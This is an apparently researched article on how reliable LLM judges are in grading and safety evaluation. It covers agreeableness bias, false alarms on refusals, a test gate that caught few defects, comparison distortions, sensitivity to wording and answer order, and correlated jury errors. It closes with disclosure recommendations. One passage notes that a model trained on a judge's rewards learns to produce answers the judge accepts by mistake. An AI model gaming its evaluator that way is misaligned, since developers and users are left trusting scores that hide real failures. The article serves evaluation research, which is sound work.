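Developers now commonly use LLM judges, like the one in Bentley and colleagues' study, to label answers as correct or incorrect, or as safe or unsafe, mainly because human grading is slow. For *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), experts needed an estimated 200 hours to label the feedback that five models gave on 366 student programs. A developer who tests new versions every week can't spend that long on each one.

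*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) points out that safety benchmarks often treat a judge's verdicts as correct labels, and that model rankings, deployment decisions and reports of safety testing then rely on them. A judge that accepts too many answers can make an unsafe model look ready for release, and one that rejects too many can hold back a safe model. Developers can also train a model by rewarding answers that the judge accepts. The model then learns to produce such answers, including those the judge accepts by mistake.

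### Judges that accept wrong answers

Jain and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then labelled all the feedback "valid" or "invalid". Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong fix or referred to code that wasn't there. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. The researchers call this agreeableness bias.

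A judge can be highly accurate despite this bias. A judge exactly at these limits, accepting 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, would be right 91% of the time, but a program that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. The bias also makes differences between models look smaller. The experts accepted 95.4% of Claude Opus 3's feedback and 86.5% of GPT-4's, a gap of 8.9 points. This judge would shrink every gap to 21% of its true size, so it would put the two models less than 2 points apart.

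The table gives d' and c with acceptance as the positive label, calculated from the published rates.

| Labeller | Valid feedback accepted | Invalid feedback rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge exactly at the limits | 96% | 25% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Panel of 14 judges, any 4 can reject | 95.5% | 30.9% | 1.20 | −1.10 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected more invalid feedback than any other judge but accepted the least valid feedback. Jain and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can write good feedback and still judge poorly. Measured by d', however, it told valid feedback from invalid about as well as a judge at the limits and was just stricter. Its strictness would still distort the total more, because so little of the feedback was invalid. If 92.5% of feedback is valid, it would accept about 81% of all feedback, while the judge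 at the limits would accept 94%.

Some of the agreeableness may come from the prompt. It contained one solved example, in which the feedback printed in the paper is labelled "valid", and judges can pick up a bias from their examples. Judges of correctness also do not always accept too many answers. With balanced examples, Ahmad and colleagues' video judge accepted about as many answers as people did.

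As one remedy, Jain and colleagues tried a minority veto, in which the panel rejects a piece of feedback if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. On cleaned data, the panel's estimate of a model's share of valid feedback was off by at most 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. But the veto still let through 69% of the invalid feedback, and the researchers needed expert labels to find that four was the best threshold.

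They also tried a regression that links the share of feedback a judge accepts to the model's true share of valid feedback and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It uses the earlier formula for the flagged share, with acceptance as the positive label. With 14 models and 14 judges, this gives 196 equations and 42 unknowns. The regression finds the values that best fit the equations while staying close to the expert labels. Its error was up to 15.8 points without any expert labels, and 1.2 points on the sixth model when it had labels for the other five.

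Jain and colleagues describe the method's error of 1.2 points as twice as good as the best panel's 2.8. This may overstate the method's advantage, because 1.2 appears to be an average over the six models, while 2.8 is the largest error. Four of the six models also had nearly the same share of valid feedback. Ignoring the judges and guessing each model's share from the median of the other five would have given an average error of only 1.8 points, though the error for GPT-4 would have been 6.6. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, which was false in Fiedler's test on biology questions.

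### Judges that flag safe answers

A safety judge can instead be biased towards rejecting answers. In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a way to make models that take spoken questions refuse harmful ones more often. They used an LLM judge to measure how many unsafe answers remained, then checked it against human labels on 500 answers. The labellers did not know the judge's verdict, which model had answered or whether the method had been applied.

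| | Judge: "unsafe" | Judge: "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: unsafe (186)** | 183 | 3 |
| **Humans: safe (314)** | 43 | 271 |

The judge labelled 45% of the answers unsafe, while people labelled 37% unsafe. With "unsafe" as the positive label, the judge's d' is about 3.2 and its criterion about −0.5. It was therefore much better at its task than the feedback judges were at theirs, but it clearly favoured "unsafe".

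In all 43 false alarms, the model refused the request and then added harmless material on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous or what the person could legally do instead. Lin and colleagues think the judge responded to the topic rather than to the content of the answer. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts might teach it to refuse without explaining why.

The leaning also varies between judges. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers, all written by GPT-4o mini. Three hundred of the questions were about automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other five judges by labelling most of these answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The judges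 were closer to each other on 56 questions about violence, crime and similar subjects. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right about the advice. The disagreement may be mostly about what "safe" means.

### An alarm that never sounds

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automated agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An LLM judge scored each test conversation, and a separate gate decided whether the conversation passed. In one batch, people who read the full transcripts found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the readers confirmed 23 defects, none of which the gate had caught. Pooled over all the batches, the gate caught about 18% of the recurring problems. This figure is rough, since two out of nine is compatible with rates from 6% to 55%.

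The gate ignored the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule, so these misses don't show that the judge favoured "pass". The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but none of these notes caused a conversation to fail. Of the 125 notes, 114 concerned order confirmations or the contents of the basket. The scoring rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so 113 of those 114 ended up under tone of voice.

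Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often noticed the defects and that the system discarded what it noticed. They support the second claim well, but they did not test the first by checking the judge's notes against human labels. In a separate sample of 80 conversations, two people working independently found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%), while the judge had written notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If the two sets are comparable, most of the notes were false alarms, and connecting them to the gate, which now never fails a conversation, would make it fail more than half.

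When a gate flags no failures, the result means little unless someone has measured the gate's sensitivity. If it flags none of 100 conversations, we can be 95% confident that it would flag fewer than 3% of conversations overall. If the gate catches 90% of defective conversations, at most about 3% are defective. If it catches 20%, the share could be as high as 15%. If it catches none, which is consistent with its missing all 23 defects, any share is possible. A prevalence correction can't help, because there are no flags to scale up.

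The test conversations probably contained more long and complicated orders than real customers would place, so the gate might do better in normal use. But the human reviewers missed defects too. The two people who read the 80 conversations agreed on only eight defective ones.

### When an upper bound misleads

Lin and colleagues argue that their judge's errors do not undermine their conclusions. Nearly all the errors are safe answers labelled "unsafe", so they treat the judge's scores as upper bounds on the true share of unsafe answers and infer that their method's benefit is, if anything, larger than reported.

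The argument is reasonable for a single score, because at the judge's measured error rates, missed labels would outnumber false alarms only if about 90% or more of the answers were unsafe. The claim about the benefit also requires the judge to have the same error rates with and without the defence. If it does, every measured difference is about 85% of its true size (98.4% − 13.7%), so the true benefit is larger than the measured one.

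The argument fails if the judge's error rates differ. Suppose a judge never misses an unsafe answer but sometimes flags a refusal that includes an explanation. System X usually explains its refusals, and system Y refuses in one sentence.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly unsafe | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Safe answers wrongly flagged | 180 of 900 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
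| Labelled unsafe in total | 280 (28%) | 240 (24%) |

The judge's scores of 28% for X and 24% for Y are valid upper bounds on their true rates of unsafe answers, which are 10% and 20%. But the scores make X look more dangerous than Y, although X gives half as many unsafe answers.

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula for this distortion. For each system, let p be the true share of unsafe answers, α the share of safe answers that the judge wrongly flags and β the share of unsafe answers that it misses. The error in the system's score is then

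b = α(1 − p) − βp

and the error in the comparison is b for X minus b for Y. Here that is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14. The 14 points turn X's true lead of 10 points into an apparent deficit of 4.

The judge's false alarms could make SARSteer look less or more effective than it is. If the defence leads models to refuse and then explain more often, it produces extra false alarms, and the scores understate its benefit. If it leads them to refuse curtly, most of the false alarms come from the undefended models, and the scores overstate its benefit. The 500 answers came from models with and without the defence, but Lin and colleagues report the errors only for all the answers together.

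Crayton measured such a distortion between prompts rather than between systems. Six models answered 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that don't exist, and then received different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim, using fixed rules and, for unclear cases, an LLM judge. On a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer had an F1 of 0.916, which most researchers would accept, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. With only 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain this spread, so the more important test used the same 300 cases under each of four prompts.

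| Change in the share of unsupported claims | Automatic scorer | Reference labels (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| User expresses certainty, compared with a neutral prompt | +9.3 points | +2.3 (−3.2 to +7.8) |
| User also insists that the thing exists and wants a direct answer, compared with a neutral prompt | +11.3 points | +7.0 (+2.1 to +11.8) |

A researcher using only the automatic scorer would have reported that a certain tone makes models invent facts. With the reference labels, it is unclear whether tone has any effect, and the effect of insistence is smaller but still present. The reference labels came from another language model, not from people, and changing seven of the 600 labels behind the 2.3-point difference would eliminate it. The study therefore shows that two reasonable scorers can lead to different conclusions, but it does not establish which is right.

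Crayton also tried correcting the estimated effect of insistence, using separate error rates for each prompt. The corrected estimate was +3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling both sides of the comparison on the same cases gave a far more precise estimate.

### Rewording the policy or the answer

A safety judge usually works from a written policy, so its verdicts should depend on the policy's meaning and not on its wording. Weng and colleagues tested this on records of AI agents at work. A model reworded the policy, for example by moving the exceptions to the front, and three people confirmed that the meaning was the same. Because a judge's verdicts can change even when the prompt stays the same, the researchers subtracted the rate of change between identical runs from the rate of change after rewording.

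| Judge | Verdicts changed by equivalent rewording, above rerun noise | Verdicts changed by a more lenient policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | 59.0% |

These are averages over three kinds of equivalent rewording. Moving the exceptions changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts above the noise. This is the highest figure Weng and colleagues discuss, though their results also show 10.4% for Gemini after a change of sentence structure. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

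One paper concludes that judges respond about as strongly to changes in a policy's wording as to changes in its meaning, and cannot tell the two apart, but its figures don't support this. For every judge, making the policy more lenient changed at least three times as many verdicts as any rewording that kept the meaning the same, and almost all of those verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should.

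The result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only large recent model in the test, is also better than its "fragile" rating suggests. Rewording had no effect on its verdicts beyond the noise. It was rated fragile because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear-cut cases under equivalent rewordings. But half of the sampled cases with ambiguity labels were clear-cut, and three of the five rewordings were equivalent. If the same mix applied to GPT-5.6 Sol, about 30% of random changes would fall in that category.

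The large effect of a policy's leniency matters more for published scores. A judge may reverse most of its verdicts on the same behaviour if the policy prohibits only clear and significant violations instead of any violation, so readers need the text of the policy to interpret a score such as "12% unsafe".

Superficial features of the answer can also change a verdict. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 judges two copies of the same answer, one of which began with an added apology for being unable to respond. The judges had to say which copy was safer, and the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy with the apology almost every time, while Command R tended to choose the other.

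In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The order of the answers had a larger effect, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably less sensitive to such features, so a good agreement score would not have revealed this sensitivity.

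The judges in that study are now old, but newer ones can still be sensitive to order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on which of two answers was better when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, changed 32%.

Consistency across rewordings or languages does not prove that a judge works, because a judge with extreme label bias is also consistent. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the regulated-advice answers into five languages, Command A gave the same safety label across languages 98.7% of the time. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09 because it gave nearly all the answers the same label. Claude Haiku 4.5's labels matched across languages less often, 80% of the time, but its alpha was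 higher, at 0.58. GPT-4o mini, which was judging its own answers, gave every one of them the same label.

### Why more judges add little

One remedy is to take the majority verdict of several judges. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time. The gain is usually smaller because errors are rarely independent, as the same difficult answers mislead different judges.

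Yang and colleagues formed juries by asking one model the same question several times, then measured how closely the errors coincided. On 419 deliberately misleading comparisons, the error correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries from a Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries from a MiniMax model. Using a formula that accounts for this correlation, they predicted the juries' accuracy to within 2 percentage points. By that formula, five votes from our 80% judge would be right 80.0% of the time at a correlation of 0.95, and only 80.7% at 0.7.

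In the paper's example, a jury of five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The example poorly illustrates the benefit lost when votes aren't independent, because independent votes from a judge that is wrong more than half the time would have lowered accuracy.

Juries of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. The feedback judges in Jain and colleagues' study came from several companies, yet none of the 14 rejected more than a quarter of the invalid feedback. If each had independently missed 75% of it, all 14 would have missed the same item less than 2% of the time. A voting rule can't catch a defect that no judge reports, because it only changes how many votes a rejection needs, much as a new cut-off changes the threshold for a single model.

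Mixed juries are more promising against errors that the judges don't share. When Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, different judges changed different verdicts, with less than 20% overlap between any two judges. A majority vote might therefore cancel many of these changes, but the researchers did not test this. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that carefully chosen juries agreed better with people and were less sensitive to apologies and similar features, although some sensitivity remained.

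### What a safety report should disclose

Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card", a short standard form for a judge's reliability and settings, and Yang and colleagues and Crayton propose similar records. Combining their proposals with the problems above, a safety report that relies on an LLM judge should give:

- **The whole instrument.** This means the judge's exact version and settings, the full prompt with its policy and any solved examples, and the rule that turns verdicts into a pass or a fail. Zhang and colleagues' gate would have looked very different with that rule in view.
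- **The treatment of unreadable verdicts.** Gemini 3 Flash often returned output that Weng and colleagues' program could not read. Counting those cases as changed verdicts raises its figure for equivalent rewording from 7.6% to 26.6%.
- **The four counts from a human check, separately for each system.** The report should also state how the developer chose the sample. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.92 on the balanced sample but 0.67 on one with extra difficult cases.
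- **The human labellers' instructions and disagreements.** Otherwise, readers can't tell a judge's error from a dispute about what counts as unsafe.
- **The effect of irrelevant changes.** The developer should rerun the judge unchanged, with an equivalent policy and, for comparisons, with the answers in the opposite order.
- **For a jury, the correlation between its members' errors.** The number of judges alone says little about how much they add.

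If the report ranks systems or claims an improvement, it should also compare the difference in the judge's labels with the difference in human labels on the same cases, and give a confidence interval. These checks are expensive because they need many human labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two false positive rates takes about 292 truly negative answers for each system or prompt. A developer who can't afford that many labels can still publish the judge's scores, but shouldn't claim that one system is safer than another when a plausible difference in the judge's errors could explain the gap.
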